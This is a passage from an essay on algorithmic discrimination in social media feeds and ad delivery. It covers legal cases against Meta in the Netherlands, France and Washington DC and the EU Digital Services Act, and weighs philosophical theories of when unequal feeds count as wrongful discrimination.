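Bannor says Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm used gender, along with age, interests and location. If so, a lawyer might have argued that this was direct discrimination, which EU law rarely allows a company to justify. A company can justify indirect discrimination if it shows that it has a legitimate aim and needs the practice to achieve it. Showing people relevant ads is a legitimate aim, but it is harder for Meta to argue that it needs such skewed audiences when it has built a system in the United States to reduce the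 skew.

The Institute did not find age discrimination, although Bannor says the ads reached some age groups more than others. Uneven delivery alone was evidently not enough for a finding of discrimination.

France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, decided in late 2025 that Meta's algorithms discriminated unlawfully and gave the company three months to fix the problem. Neither its decisions nor the Dutch body's bind a company the way a court judgment does. Meta also argued throughout the Dutch case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

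### College ads in Washington

The Equal Rights Center, an American civil rights group, sued Meta in the District of Columbia in February 2025. Its complaint, *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025), alleges that Meta steers for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to white users. The group says this denies Black users valuable information and stigmatises them as less able.

Meta asked the Superior Court of the District of Columbia to dismiss the case, but the court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, dated 24 July 2025, lets it continue. The District's Human Rights Act guarantees equal enjoyment of the services of any "public accommodation", which includes businesses with no physical premises. The Equal Rights Center argues that Facebook and Instagram are public accommodations and that personalised ads are a service they give users. Judge Yvonne Williams called this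 an "archetypal" allegation of a breach of the Act.

The court hasn't decided whether Meta steers ads by race, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss must assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. It also allowed a claim of disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination, to proceed because the complaint tied a specific practice to a specific disparity. It did not consider whether Meta could justify the disparity.

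Meta also relied on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what other people publish. It argued that it couldn't be liable for the ads because colleges wrote them. Williams answered that the alleged harm comes from Meta's steering, not from anything in the ads. A California appeals court also rejected a Section 230 defense in a case about insurance ads that allegedly didn't reach women and older people, The Verge Today reported. But in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Facebook's ranking of extremist posts.

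Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* still listed the Washington case as ongoing in November 2025.

Brody expects Meta to argue in its defense that it shows people the ads most relevant to them. He answers with *Henderson v. United States*, a 1950 Supreme Court decision on segregated railway dining cars. The railway had argued that Black passengers asked for fewer meals. The Court replied that serving Black passengers on average doesn't help the one who can't get a meal. By the same reasoning, a Black student who wants a public college loses out even if Meta is right about the average Black user.

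This is a strong reply to a defence based on averages, but the comparison isn't exact. The railway refused a passenger who had asked for a meal and whose race it could see. Meta's system ranks ads for someone who hasn't asked for any, and it may be responding to that person's own clicks. Brody's argument is strongest if Meta infers what a student wants from race or a proxy for it, which the Equal Rights Center still has to prove.

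### The change in American policy

The federal government has become much less willing to bring disparate impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to give such cases the lowest possible priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive federal money.

Neither step repealed an anti-discrimination statute. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and an executive order can't overrule that. Private groups can therefore still sue, but they have fewer resources than the government and can't start a federal investigation. Brody recommends state consumer protection law as another route, since a platform that promises relevant ads and secretly selects them by race may be deceiving its users. The Washington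 complaint makes that claim too.

### Why an ordinary feed usually falls outside the law

Suppose Mara complains that her feed shows her crime news because it groups her with men. Her claim would first need to rest on a protected attribute, such as sex. An interest in cars isn't protected, and politics often isn't either. The main EU equality directives don't list political opinion, although they protect religion and belief at work. The District of Columbia does protect political affiliation, so a Democrat there could meet this first requirement, unlike in many other places.

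Her complaint would also have to concern a field that the law covers. Most of the cases above are about jobs, housing, credit or education. EU law bans sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services, but the directive excludes the content of media and advertising. Job ads come under employment law instead. EU law on race covers more, including education and services in general, and has no such exception for media.

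Mara would then have to show a disadvantage. A woman who never sees a job vacancy misses the chance to apply for it. It is much harder to say what Mara loses when a report about a strike replaces one about school meals. The YouTube audit by Tan and colleagues found that the political videos recommended to male-coded accounts included more about law and crime, but a court would want to know which group was worse off.

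Even then, the platform could try to justify the result. Ranking entertainment by what people watch has an obvious purpose, and people can look elsewhere for the news. Those arguments are weaker for job ads, because a user who isn't shown an ad may not learn that the job exists before applications close.

The law therefore depends more on what somebody loses by not seeing an item than on whether the item is an ad. If an employer posted a vacancy as an ordinary video and the feed showed it mostly to men, the same equality rules might apply, even though the video isn't a paid ad. The Washington case could extend the law further. If personalised ads are a service that a platform must provide equally, a personalised feed looks like such a service too, and it is closer to the reason people use the platform. A plaintiff would still have to show that one group got a worse service and not just a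 different one.

### People grouped by what they like

Jonas watches baking videos, so a system might group him mainly with women and never show him the mechanic's job. He would miss the same chance as those women. But he isn't a woman, and the platform could say it didn't know anyone's sex and responded only to an interest in baking.

In *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising* (2020), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter examines affinity profiling, which groups people by their presumed interests instead of their personal traits. She proposes addressing it through discrimination by association, a doctrine that protects people who suffer because of a link with a protected group, even if they don't belong to that group.

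The EU's Court of Justice applied this idea in a 2015 case about a Bulgarian electricity company. The company had put its meters about six metres up, too high to read, in a district where most residents were Roma. The court held that a shopkeeper there who wasn't Roma could still complain, because the practice harmed her along with her neighbours.

Under Wachter's approach, Jonas could complain alongside the women in his group. Nobody would have to prove or reveal a sensitive trait to sue, and a platform couldn't avoid liability by saying it had guessed someone's sex or religion wrongly. Both points help users who don't know how a system has classified them.

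A court is less certain to accept the link. The shopkeeper worked among the people the company had stigmatised, while Jonas shares only a viewing pattern with strangers. Even under the proposal, he would still have to meet the other legal requirements. If he missed only a report about a strike, he would have as much trouble as Mara showing a disadvantage. And if the system grouped him with people who buy novelty sweaters, he might not be associated with any protected group.

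### What the Digital Services Act adds

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates profiling without requiring proof of discrimination. Article 26(3) bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation. In June 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target EU users by the groups they had joined, after the European Commission asked whether this could reveal such data.

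The ban doesn't cover the Dutch job ads, because sex and age aren't special categories. It also applies only to ads, so a platform doesn't break it by using someone's political interests to rank ordinary posts.

For feeds, Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option without profiling for each recommender system. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and, where they offer several versions, to let users choose between them. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) describes how Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, used these rules against Meta before the Dutch elections of October 2025. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but it was hard to find, and the apps went back to the profiled feed whenever a user started a new session.

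On 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam found that Meta had broken both articles. It ordered the company to make a user's choice permanent within two weeks or pay €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. A document from Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publication service, gives the deadline as 31 December 2025. The order covers only users in the Netherlands.

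The court was protecting people's right to choose how they get information, not to equal treatment, so Mara could win such a case without comparing her feed with anyone else's. If she turned profiling off, her engine clips would no longer affect which news she saw, but the law wouldn't require the platform to change what it showed people who left profiling on.

American users may get a similar choice. *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to offer a non-personalised feed in an August 2026 settlement with US states over harm to young users. The case was about addiction, so the states didn't have to show that Meta had treated any group worse than another.

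## Does showing people different content count as discrimination?

The limits of the law don't settle whether ordinary feeds discriminate, since an employer can discriminate even in a country that has no law against it. The answer depends partly on what "discriminate" means.

In its plainest sense, "discriminate" means to tell things apart. Every recommender system does this, and *Challenging Algorithmic Profiling* (Mann and Matzner, 2020) describes it as the fundamental aim of profiling. A system that couldn't tell two users apart would have to show them the same videos, so discrimination in this sense is not enough reason to object to a feed.

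Critics who call feeds discriminatory usually mean that a platform treats someone worse because of a group they belong to. Such treatment isn't always wrong. Refusing blind people a driving licence treats them worse because they are blind, and few would call it unjust. But many people use "discrimination" in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* calls a moralised sense, which covers only wrongful treatment. They have to decide that a feed treats people wrongly before they can call it discriminatory. To find out what feeds do, it helps to ask first whether they treat anyone worse because of a group they belong to, and to consider afterwards whether that is wrong.

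Showing people different content isn't enough to count as discrimination, because Mara's feed differs from Jonas's exactly as much as his differs from hers. Apartheid treated white South Africans differently from Black South Africans, but it would be odd to say it discriminated against both. A low overlap between men's and women's feeds is therefore not evidence of discrimination until someone shows which group has the worse feed.

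### Four conditions

The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whose main book on the subject is *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), gives a definition that makes the claim easier to test. Put in terms of a platform and two users, the platform discriminates against Mara in relation to Jonas if it meets four conditions:

1. Mara has a trait that Jonas lacks, or the platform believes she does.
2. The platform treats her worse than it treats him, or would treat him.
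3. It does so because of the trait, or because of its belief about the trait.
4. The trait is membership of a socially salient group, meaning a group that affects how people deal with each other in many areas of life.

A platform that hid a vacancy for a mechanic from women because they were women would meet all four conditions. Mara is a woman and Jonas isn't, she loses a chance that he gets, her sex is the reason, and sex matters almost everywhere in social life.

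The condition about traits includes beliefs about who has them because discriminators make mistakes. In 2002 a bar in a Romanian town turned away several Roma men, and an employee pointed to a sign saying that it didn't serve Roma. If the bar had turned away someone it wrongly took for Roma, it would have discriminated against him too. A feed can make a similar mistake by grouping Mara with men because she replays engine clips, if a list of numbers can count as a belief.

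Her news feed less clearly meets the other conditions. It isn't obvious that a report about a strike is worse than one about school meals, that she gets it because of her sex, or that the people the system groups her with form a socially salient group.

### Worse by whose standard?

One possible standard is what the user prefers. A feed is designed to show Mara what she will respond to and Jonas what he will respond to, so if its predictions are equally good for both, neither has the worse feed. But the predictions may be better for some users than for others. Suppose a model was trained mostly on men's data, and 80 of every 100 videos it picks for the average man suit him, but only 60 of every 100 it picks for the average woman suit her. Women then get a worse service by their own preferences, even though the company gives everyone's preferences the same weight.

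Another standard is what is good for the user. Jonas may never click on job advertisements and still be worse off for not seeing one. This standard also covers things people can't yet prefer because they don't know about them, but someone else has to judge what is good for the user.

A standard based on civic information is about what people need to know to vote and take part in public life. In the YouTube audit by Tan and colleagues, the "female-coded" accounts, which watched style videos and vlogs, were recommended more political videos, on a wider range of issues, than the "male-coded" accounts, which watched cars and gaming. By that measure, the male-coded accounts had the worse feed. But more of the political videos recommended to them were about defence and about law and crime, so someone who thinks voters need those subjects most could say that the female-coded accounts did worse.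 The audit's data can't settle which feed was worse by this standard.

The right standard for judging a feed probably depends on what people use the content for. It seems fair to choose comedy clips by people's preferences, but job vacancies are better chosen by what would benefit them. There is no agreed standard for news, so discrimination is hardest to establish there, even though that is where critics allege it most often. Sahlgren (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, avoids the problem by leaving out recommender systems and concentrating on decisions such as credit scoring, which clearly affect a person's social and economic position.

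Personalisation could be discriminatory even if, as platforms might argue, it improves everyone's feed. In the early twentieth century, Harvard had a quota for Jewish students. It gave Jewish applicants a valuable chance of admission, but a smaller one than it gave Christians. Similarly, personalisation could put women at a disadvantage by improving their feeds a little and men's feeds a lot.

### Worse than whom?

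The result also depends on whom Mara is compared with. The invented figures below show how many engineering vacancies appear in every 1,000 items.

| User | Engineering vacancies |
|---|---|
| Average man | 8 |
| Man who watches the same videos as Mara | 6 |
| Mara | 6 |
| Average woman | 3 |

Mara does worse than the average man, better than the average woman, and exactly as well as a man with her habits. Each comparison is accurate, but we can't tell from the figures which one matters.

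According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moral principles determine which groups should be compared when deciding whether someone has been discriminated against. When the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, the right comparison for Black pupils in Kansas was with white pupils there. Kansas couldn't have defended itself by pointing out that Black South Africans were no better off, because its duty was to treat its own citizens equally.

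It is less clear what a platform owes its users. If it only has to ignore their sex, the right comparison is with the man who watches the same videos, and Mara has no complaint. If it has to make sure that vacancies reach women as well as men, what women and men see on average matters, and women as a group have a complaint, even though Mara loses little.

Personalisation adds a practical difficulty, because there is no standard feed to compare anyone's with. Researchers can still compare groups defined by sex or race by averaging over many users, as they did with job advertisements. For these groups, Mann and Matzner go too far in saying that treatment may become so specific to each person that direct comparisons lose their meaning. Comparison is much harder for a group that only the system can recognise, because outsiders don't know whose feeds to average.

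Some philosophers doubt that discrimination is about comparison at all. Denise Réaume points out that people who sue because they can't vote want the vote, and wouldn't be satisfied if the state abolished voting for everyone. If discrimination were only a gap between groups, a platform that hides job vacancies from women could end it by hiding them from men too. Meta's system for correcting skewed advertisements sometimes did something like this by showing an advertisement to fewer people in both groups being compared.

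The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that taking the vote from everyone would be a serious wrong, but a different one from discrimination. That seems right, so users can still have a valid complaint against a platform that has stopped discriminating.

### Because of sex, or because of engine clips?

The phrase "because of" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can refer to someone's reason for acting, as ethnicity was for the Romanian bar, or to whatever explains why a disadvantage falls on one group more than another.

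*Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case, shows the difference. A company in North Carolina used a written test to decide promotions, and almost all its Black employees failed to qualify. Nobody accused the company of using the test out of prejudice. But the test didn't measure skills that the jobs required, and Black employees did badly on it because the state had long given Black children much worse schooling.

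A feed that has no data on sex is more like the company in *Griggs* than like the bar. If women see fewer engineering vacancies because fewer of them watch engine clips, sex helps explain the result, but the system doesn't select vacancies on the basis of sex. Most legal systems can treat such a case as indirect discrimination, but some philosophers think that is a misuse of the word. Iris Marion Young wanted to keep "discrimination" for deliberate policies of exclusion or preference and call the unjust results of social structures oppression. Matt Cavanagh argued that people who object to unequal results are objecting to something that can result from discrimination but also from other causes.

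Defenders of the wider use reply that the company's test let an earlier injustice in schools affect promotions, and that the word "discrimination" draws attention to that link. This argument works well for job advertisements, which can turn past segregation at work into future segregation. It is weaker for Mara's news, because someone would have to show which earlier injustice her taste for engine clips carries forward.

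Courts have often tested for discrimination by imagining that one fact about a person were different. According to a ruling quoted in a Phenomenal World essay, the central question is whether an employer would have acted differently if the employee's race, and nothing else, had been different. Morosini and colleagues applied much the same test to X's feed by changing an account's name or birth date while keeping the way it reacted to posts the same. On average, the feed hardly changed.

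In *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?* (2024), Lily Hu, a philosopher at Yale, asks when a decision based on something correlated with race is a decision based on race. The usual method is to identify the causal effects of race and then decide which of them count. In a 2022 talk on the same argument, Hu said that this method fails "to get off the ground" and proposed starting from a constructivist theory of race instead.

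On a constructivist view, societies make race through how people live and how others treat them. It is then hard to say what changing only someone's race would mean. If we imagine a Black American with a white American's neighbourhood, schooling and treatment by the police, we may have removed much of what being Black in America consists of. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) examines a related assumption in the social sciences, where researchers commonly define the effect of race as the effect of perceiving it.

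Suppose Netflix chooses which posters to show a member based only on how many films with Black leads they have watched. A defender of the causal test would say that Netflix is responding to viewing history and therefore not to race. A constructivist could answer that wanting to see Black actors on screen is tied to what race means in the United States, so responding to that preference is a way of responding to race. The same argument would be much weaker for a preference that correlated with race for no social reason, such as preferring one brand of phone charger.

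The constructivist view makes the condition about reasons easier to meet but leaves the other conditions unchanged, including the condition that people are treated worse. On this view, a service that recommends gospel music to people who play gospel music would be treating them according to race. It still wouldn't be discriminating against them, because recommending music they like doesn't treat them worse.

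Another approach is to ask how closely the system's signals match the attribute. Davies and Douglas (2020), in *Learning to Discriminate*, discuss software that predicts reoffending. If developers withhold race, the software might still learn a perfect proxy, a combination of other data that picks out the same people, and withholding race would then achieve very little. Feeds use weaker proxies. Ganhör and colleagues, for example, could only imperfectly recover gender from a film recommender's data.

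Researchers have not agreed on when a correlated signal becomes a proxy. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* calls the definition "far from obvious", even for familiar examples such as zip codes and past arrests. In *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, Kassam and Marino (2022) put less weight on what data a system has and draw on structural theories of racism, which look at how unequal power keeps some groups subordinate. On that approach, a critic of Mara's feed would need to show that it helps keep women in a weaker position.

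### Groups with no name

The requirement of social salience excludes many of the groups that recommenders form. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) describes groups that are easy to understand but have no legal protection, such as dog owners, video gamers and "sad teens". It also describes groups that make no sense to people because the system has formed them from data such as mouse movements or the pixels in a picture.

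Neither kind usually has a history of exclusion, a shared identity or a stereotype attached to it. Membership may last only a few days and have no effect outside one app. So under Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, a platform couldn't discriminate against such a group, however badly it treated the members.

Benjamin Eidelson, another philosopher of discrimination, thinks the requirement is a mistake. He argues that an employer who hires by hair colour discriminates, even in a society where hair colour has no social significance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that without the requirement almost any wrong could count as discrimination. A burglar who picks the house with the weakest lock treats its owner worse than the neighbours because of a difference between them, but it isn't useful to call this discrimination.

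Mann and Matzner call disadvantages that fall on these new groups emergent discrimination. In their example, a system regularly disadvantages people with a certain combination of browsing history, computer and favourite bands. They consider the objection that a system that works well only tracks real differences between people, so anyone it gets wrong has suffered an individual error. They reply that rules against discrimination do more than prevent errors, because they sometimes forbid acting on a real difference.

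This answers the objection but leaves open which real differences a system should ignore. Mann and Matzner suggest looking at the social effects of the sorting. If airport software keeps choosing the same travellers for extra checks, they lose time and become suspects. A group that began as a pattern in data can acquire social meaning this way.

A feed is less likely to have that effect because nobody else sees it. Mara's colleagues don't know which users the system has grouped her with, so they can't treat her differently because of it. If employers or insurers used the same groupings, though, she would be disadvantaged in other areas of life too.

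Wachter offers another reason to protect these groups. Anti-discrimination law is suspicious of decisions based on traits that people can't change, such as age. Algorithmic groups can put people in the same position, which Wachter calls artificial immutability, and Wachter names five sources of it:

- **Opacity:** people don't know what group they are in or how the system uses it.
- **Vagueness:** they know roughly what counts but not how much.
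- **Instability:** the criteria keep changing.
- **Involuntariness and invisibility:** the system uses behaviour that people don't control or notice.
- **Lack of a social concept:** the group corresponds to nothing that people have a word for.

Mara's feed has all five to some degree. She doesn't know whom the system compares her with, and she may not notice how long she pauses on a video. X has removed some of the vagueness by publishing its ranking weights, but it has also changed them, so a user who had learned the old rules would have had to learn new ones. Wachter argues that openness isn't enough, because knowing how a system works doesn't always give people any control over it.

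Still, "immutable" is too strong for many feeds. YouTube's recommendations adapted quickly when Hosseinmardi and colleagues changed what their accounts watched, although Zhao and colleagues found a Douyin feed that hardly changed.

A more serious problem is that Jonas has no more control over his feed than Mara has over hers. Artificial immutability may give every user a complaint about autonomy, but it doesn't show that a platform treats one user worse than another. Wachter accepts that it is often impossible to find a group that does better, but argues for extending the law because people suffer the same harm, losing access to things like loans, jobs and education. The argument is therefore strong for a system that determines who hears about a job, and much weaker for one that determines who sees a report about a strike.

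### Is political opinion the right kind of trait?

Two major human rights treaties, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights, prohibit discrimination based on political opinion, as well as race, sex and religion. People can change their religion, and hardly anyone thinks this makes religious discrimination impossible. Yet some people find it odd that the treaties include political opinion, because people choose their opinions and can change them.

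Whether an opinion marks out a socially salient group depends on the opinion and the country. In the United States, support for one of the main parties probably marks out such a group, because it affects how people feel about each other well beyond elections, whereas a view on parking charges doesn't. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon sets a stricter test for racial discrimination, which he limits to groups that have suffered widespread denigration and exclusion. If the same test applied to politics, dissidents in a one-party state would pass it, while Democrats and Republicans probably wouldn't.

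The study of X by Epstein and colleagues is a good test of the whole definition. The posts that X's ranking favoured clashed with Democrats' stated values more than with Republicans'. The two groups differ by party, which is probably a salient trait. Democrats also had the worse feed, if a good feed is one that fits its user's values. It is less clear that party was the reason. If X's ranking favoured tradition and security for everybody, party would explain who got the worse feed, but it wouldn't have guided the ranking. This isn't discrimination on Young's narrower use of the word, but on the wider use it is one of the closest things to discrimination that researchers have found in an ordinary feed.

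The people who write posts have a simpler case than the people who read them, because more reach is nearly always better for a politician. It is still hard to show that politics causes a difference in reach. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility on Twitter in 2023, but Efstratiou and colleagues found that other factors, such as how agitating the posts were, could explain the gain.

### Who does the discriminating?

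A ranking model has no attitude to women and no aims of its own, although people often say that an algorithm discriminates. Wachter argues that only the people who develop or use such a system can intend to discriminate. Similarly, in *Griggs*, it was the company that discriminated, by using a written test.

Companies can discriminate as organisations. If a university's trustees vote to exclude Jewish applicants, the university has excluded them deliberately, even if its other employees disagree. A company can also discriminate without intending to put anyone at a disadvantage. According to Lippert-Rasmussen and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employer discriminates directly if it uses unfair hiring criteria because they are convenient and doesn't care that they disadvantage women.

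This matters for platforms because they can learn what their systems do. A company that doesn't know its feed shows vacancies mainly to men may only be careless. If it learns this from an audit and leaves the feed alone because changing it would cost money, it is much more like the indifferent employer.

A company might blame its users instead, since the system learned from their clicks. If viewers swipe past videos by Black creators, the system will show those videos to fewer people even if nobody at the company is prejudiced. The legal philosopher John Gardner discusses a restaurant owner who refuses to serve Black people because most of his customers are racists and would leave. The owner is still the one turning people away, even though the prejudice is his customers'. A platform that knows why certain creators are losing their audience is in a similar position.

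### Is the word needed?

A sceptic could say that these disputes don't matter, because "discrimination" is only a label for acts that are wrong for other reasons. Hiding a vacancy from Mara is wrong because it denies her a fair chance at a job, and a sign saying "no Roma" is wrong because it degrades people. On this view, once we know why an act is wrong, we gain nothing by asking whether it also meets a definition of discrimination. We already have words for unfairness, oppression and degrading treatment, and they apply whether or not the victims share a trait.

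The sceptic's view has advantages for feeds. A critic could say what someone has lost without first proving that the people who lost it form a recognised group. Critics would also no longer use "discrimination", a word with the moral weight of segregation, for a difference in video recommendations.

The usual reply is that many of the worst injustices in history fell on people because of their group, and that describing each loss separately misses something important. Suppose two platforms each advertise ten engineering vacancies and show each vacancy to half of their users. One platform picks a new half at random for each vacancy, so a given woman has a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing all ten. The other always picks the men, so every woman misses all ten. Each vacancy reaches the same number of people on both platforms, but only the second platform has closed a profession to women.

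The sceptic can say that this is simply a denial of equal opportunity. But that would also be true if the second platform had chosen half its users at random on the first day and left them out every time. Those users would lose as many vacancies as the women did, but they would have nothing in common that would make other institutions treat them the same way. Women are likely to meet similar barriers at school, at the bank and at work, and the losses add up. We can use the word "discrimination" for that pattern and still accept that the people wronged are individual women.

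Young had the opposite worry, that talking about discrimination makes injustice look like an exception. Critics who call a feed discriminatory may look for a biased engineer or a hidden field marked "sex", when the skew may come from ordinary ranking and millions of ordinary clicks.

The reply to the sceptic is convincing for job advertisements, where the losses follow a familiar pattern and the affected group is easy to identify. It is much less convincing for Mara's news. A critic who calls her feed discriminatory still has to say what she is missing, who sees it instead, and how her sex affected what she was shown.

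## What would make unequal feeds wrong?

Rosa, the user from an earlier example who watches style videos and arts news, rarely sees videos about the economy because other people with her tastes, most of them women, have seldom clicked on them. Suppose the average man on this platform gets 40 videos about the economy in every 1,000 and the average woman gets 20. Nobody at the company planned this, and the system has no data on anyone's sex.

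People who agree on whether to call this discrimination can still disagree about whether it is wrong. Philosophers have several theories of why discrimination wrongs people, and each makes a different fact about Rosa's feed important. Comparing her feed with a second case helps show which facts matter. In that case, the platform and the clicks are the same, but the videos are replaced with an advertisement for a trainee analyst's job at a bank, and the advertisement reaches two men for every woman.

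### Does the feed demean women?

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman holds that "discrimination is wrong when it demeans". Demeaning people means treating them in a way that, given the social context, marks them as worth less than others, whether or not it harms them. *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?* (Reinhardt, 2024) retells Hellman's best-known example, from Nelson Mandela's autobiography. Prisons in apartheid South Africa made Black prisoners wear shorts and gave white and Asian prisoners long trousers. Shorts suited the climate, but in the British upper-class tradition that colonists had brought, only boys wore them, so the rule treated Black men as children.

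On this view, a gap between 40 videos and 20 isn't wrong in itself, and a critic has to show what it means in Rosa's society. A platform that offered a "women's edition" without the economic news would plainly be drawing on the old stereotype that women don't understand money. Rosa's feed has no such label, and nobody looking at it would think of an insult, so the case against it is weak. The case against the job advertisement is stronger because employers openly kept women out of well-paid professions for a long time, and a practice that keeps women from hearing about bank jobs is easy to see as continuing that exclusion.

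Reinhardt thinks Hellman's view suits algorithms well, because it requires neither a bad intention nor a victim who feels demeaned, and people often can't tell that a system has treated them differently. To explain why demeaning people is wrong, which she thinks Hellman only hints at, Reinhardt draws on Kant, who held that we owe respect to every person. This respect requires us to avoid acts that deny people's dignity, but not to admire them or have any particular feeling about them.

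Hellman thinks demeaning treatment involves a comparison with how others fare. Reinhardt disagrees, arguing that the shorts would have demeaned Black prisoners even if white prisoners hadn't received long trousers. That may be right about the shorts, but it doesn't help Rosa, because nobody would find 20 videos about the economy demeaning without knowing that men get 40.

The Times Higher Education review of Hellman's book, *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, objects that her test can't rule out the use of newly invented groupings. Suppose an admissions officer believes that students whose names begin with A get more A grades, and rejects David and Denise for that reason. This has no established social meaning, so on Hellman's view it doesn't demean them. Her defenders can reasonably reply that the officer treated them unfairly without demeaning them, but then her theory has little to offer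 users whom a feed groups by their mouse movements. The objection matters less for Rosa, because women are a familiar group.

Secret discrimination is a harder case. Sahlgren applied a related theory of disrespect to algorithms and concluded that secret algorithmic discrimination may, in limited cases, be morally neutral. On Reinhardt's view, Rosa could be demeaned without knowing it. But the shorts had a meaning because people could recognise it, and a pattern that nobody has noticed may not have one yet. An audit would expose the pattern, and a company that then did nothing would seem not to care much about women's chances.

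### Judging Rosa by other people's clicks

Rosa might instead complain that the platform treats her as a typical viewer of style videos. Benjamin Eidelson argues that discrimination can fail to respect people as individuals. Respecting Rosa as an individual means giving reasonable weight to the choices she has made in shaping her life, and recognising that she may choose differently from people who resemble her.

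Whether the feed wrongs Rosa then depends on how much her own behavior counts. Suppose people like her click on 2% of the economy videos they see, so the platform starts by treating Rosa as if she had already seen 50 and clicked on one. It then shows her ten economy videos and she clicks on four. The new estimate is 5 clicks in 60, or about 8%. If the platform had instead started with 500 views and 10 clicks, the estimate would be 14 in 510, or under 3%, and her own choices would hardly have counted. Under Eidelson's principle, Rosa could object to the second system but not the first.

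One objection is that all prediction generalises. In a chapter of *Fairness and Nondiscrimination in AI Systems* (Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues, 2022), Wilfried Hinsch argues that the plea "Don't judge me by my group!" can't be a general rule, because what we know about any person comes partly from what we know about others who share some of their features. Even a prediction from Rosa's own history generalises from her past to her future. Nobody could follow the plea strictly, because it would also stop us from judging people by their past.

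Eidelson can reply that his view allows generalising, but not while ignoring better evidence about the person. Hinsch accepts something similar. He borrows Aristotle's idea of equity, which corrects a good general rule when it gives the wrong result in a particular case. It is unfair to disadvantage someone on the basis of a statistically sound profile if we know, or could easily find out, that it is wrong about her.

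Platforms can test their predictions about people more easily than most other decision-makers can. An employer can't hire every applicant to see who does well, but a platform can, with little effort, show Rosa a few videos about the economy and see how she responds. If it never shows her any, she has no chance to prove the prediction wrong.

The platform should take more care with the job advertisement than with videos, because Rosa has more to lose and her taste in videos is almost no evidence of whether she would make a good analyst. A shortcut that is good enough for choosing videos may be disrespectful when the platform uses it to decide who hears about a job.

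### Is anyone worse off?

Some philosophers put less weight on respect and more on consequences. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whose definition of discrimination appeared in the previous section, holds that what makes discrimination wrong is the harm it does. Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, develops a harm-based account for systems that sort people by proxy. On this account, such sorting is morally bad when and because it causes harm. (It may still be justified if there are strong enough reasons on the other side.)

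Thomsen first argues that unequal figures aren't bad in themselves. If a hospital system diagnoses tumours correctly for 99% of a majority group and 95% of a minority, and nobody can improve the 95%, the only way to make it equally accurate is to misdiagnose more of the majority, which would help no one. Equal rates of malignant diagnosis are no better as a goal, because if half the tumours in one group are malignant and only a fifth in the other, a perfectly accurate system will diagnose malignancy at different rates.

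This levelling-down objection applies to feeds too. The platform could close the gap between men and women by hiding half of the economy videos it shows men, but no woman would gain anything.

On the harm account, we have to ask what Rosa loses. Her feed has limited room, so each economy video would replace something else. She is worse off without a video about mortgage rates if it would have saved her money, but not if she would have swiped past it. The platform could avoid some of these losses. If its predictions are worse for women only because it hasn't trained the model well, it could help them without making anyone's feed worse. But most women probably lose little by missing a few videos.

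The job matters more, and people compete for it. Suppose the bank pays for 3,000 views, and 2,000 go to men and 1,000 to women. Giving women 500 more views would take 500 from men. The system seems to affect only who misses out, not how many people do, so it is hard to see how harm could explain why the skew is wrong. Thomsen calls this the "musical chairs" objection.

The reply is that the same loss can hurt some people more than others. Members of groups that have faced discrimination often have less money and fewer alternatives, so a missed chance hurts them more. News of the unequal treatment can also harm people who never wanted the job, by spreading stereotypes or weakening their trust. This answers the objection only where such harms actually occur. If women who wanted to work at the bank had as many other offers as men, they would lose no more than the men did, and the argument that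 the treatment was wrong would depend on its wider effects.

Another objection is that some discrimination seems wrong even if it harms nobody, as with the prison shorts. A defender can reply that humiliation is a harm, but this is less convincing if the prisoner doesn't mind. Thomsen claims only that harm can explain why indirect algorithmic discrimination is bad, and allows that there may be other reasons.

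People's choices can also do harm together even if no single choice is wrong. Arneson (2006), in *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?*, gives the example of people who choose where to live partly because of a mild racial preference, and whose combined choices might do great social harm. The women who skipped videos about the economy are in a similar position, and none of them owed it to Rosa to watch one. The platform has less of an excuse, like the restaurant owner in the previous section who turned Black people away to keep his other customers.

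### When is a burden unreasonable?

Hinsch also denies that profiling is wrong in itself, but looks at whole social practices instead of single decisions. On this view, a practice discriminates wrongfully if it puts unreasonable burdens on people, meaning burdens that its benefits can't justify when the interests of those who bear them get at least as much weight as anyone else's.

Hinsch thinks that if only one employer in town rejects women, his conduct is objectionable but isn't wrongful discrimination, because the women can find work elsewhere. They couldn't if most employers did the same. Many people will find this view hard to accept, since the employer has rejected qualified women because of their sex. Hinsch can reply that we may still condemn the employer for prejudice or lack of respect.

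Accumulation matters for feeds, whatever we call the lone employer. If only one platform leaves out economic news, Rosa can easily get it elsewhere. But if every platform leaves it out because they have all learned from the same habits, she may have to go looking for news that men get without asking.

Hinsch proposes an index for judging how fair a profile is:

Fairness = β × (C ÷ A) − (D ÷ B)

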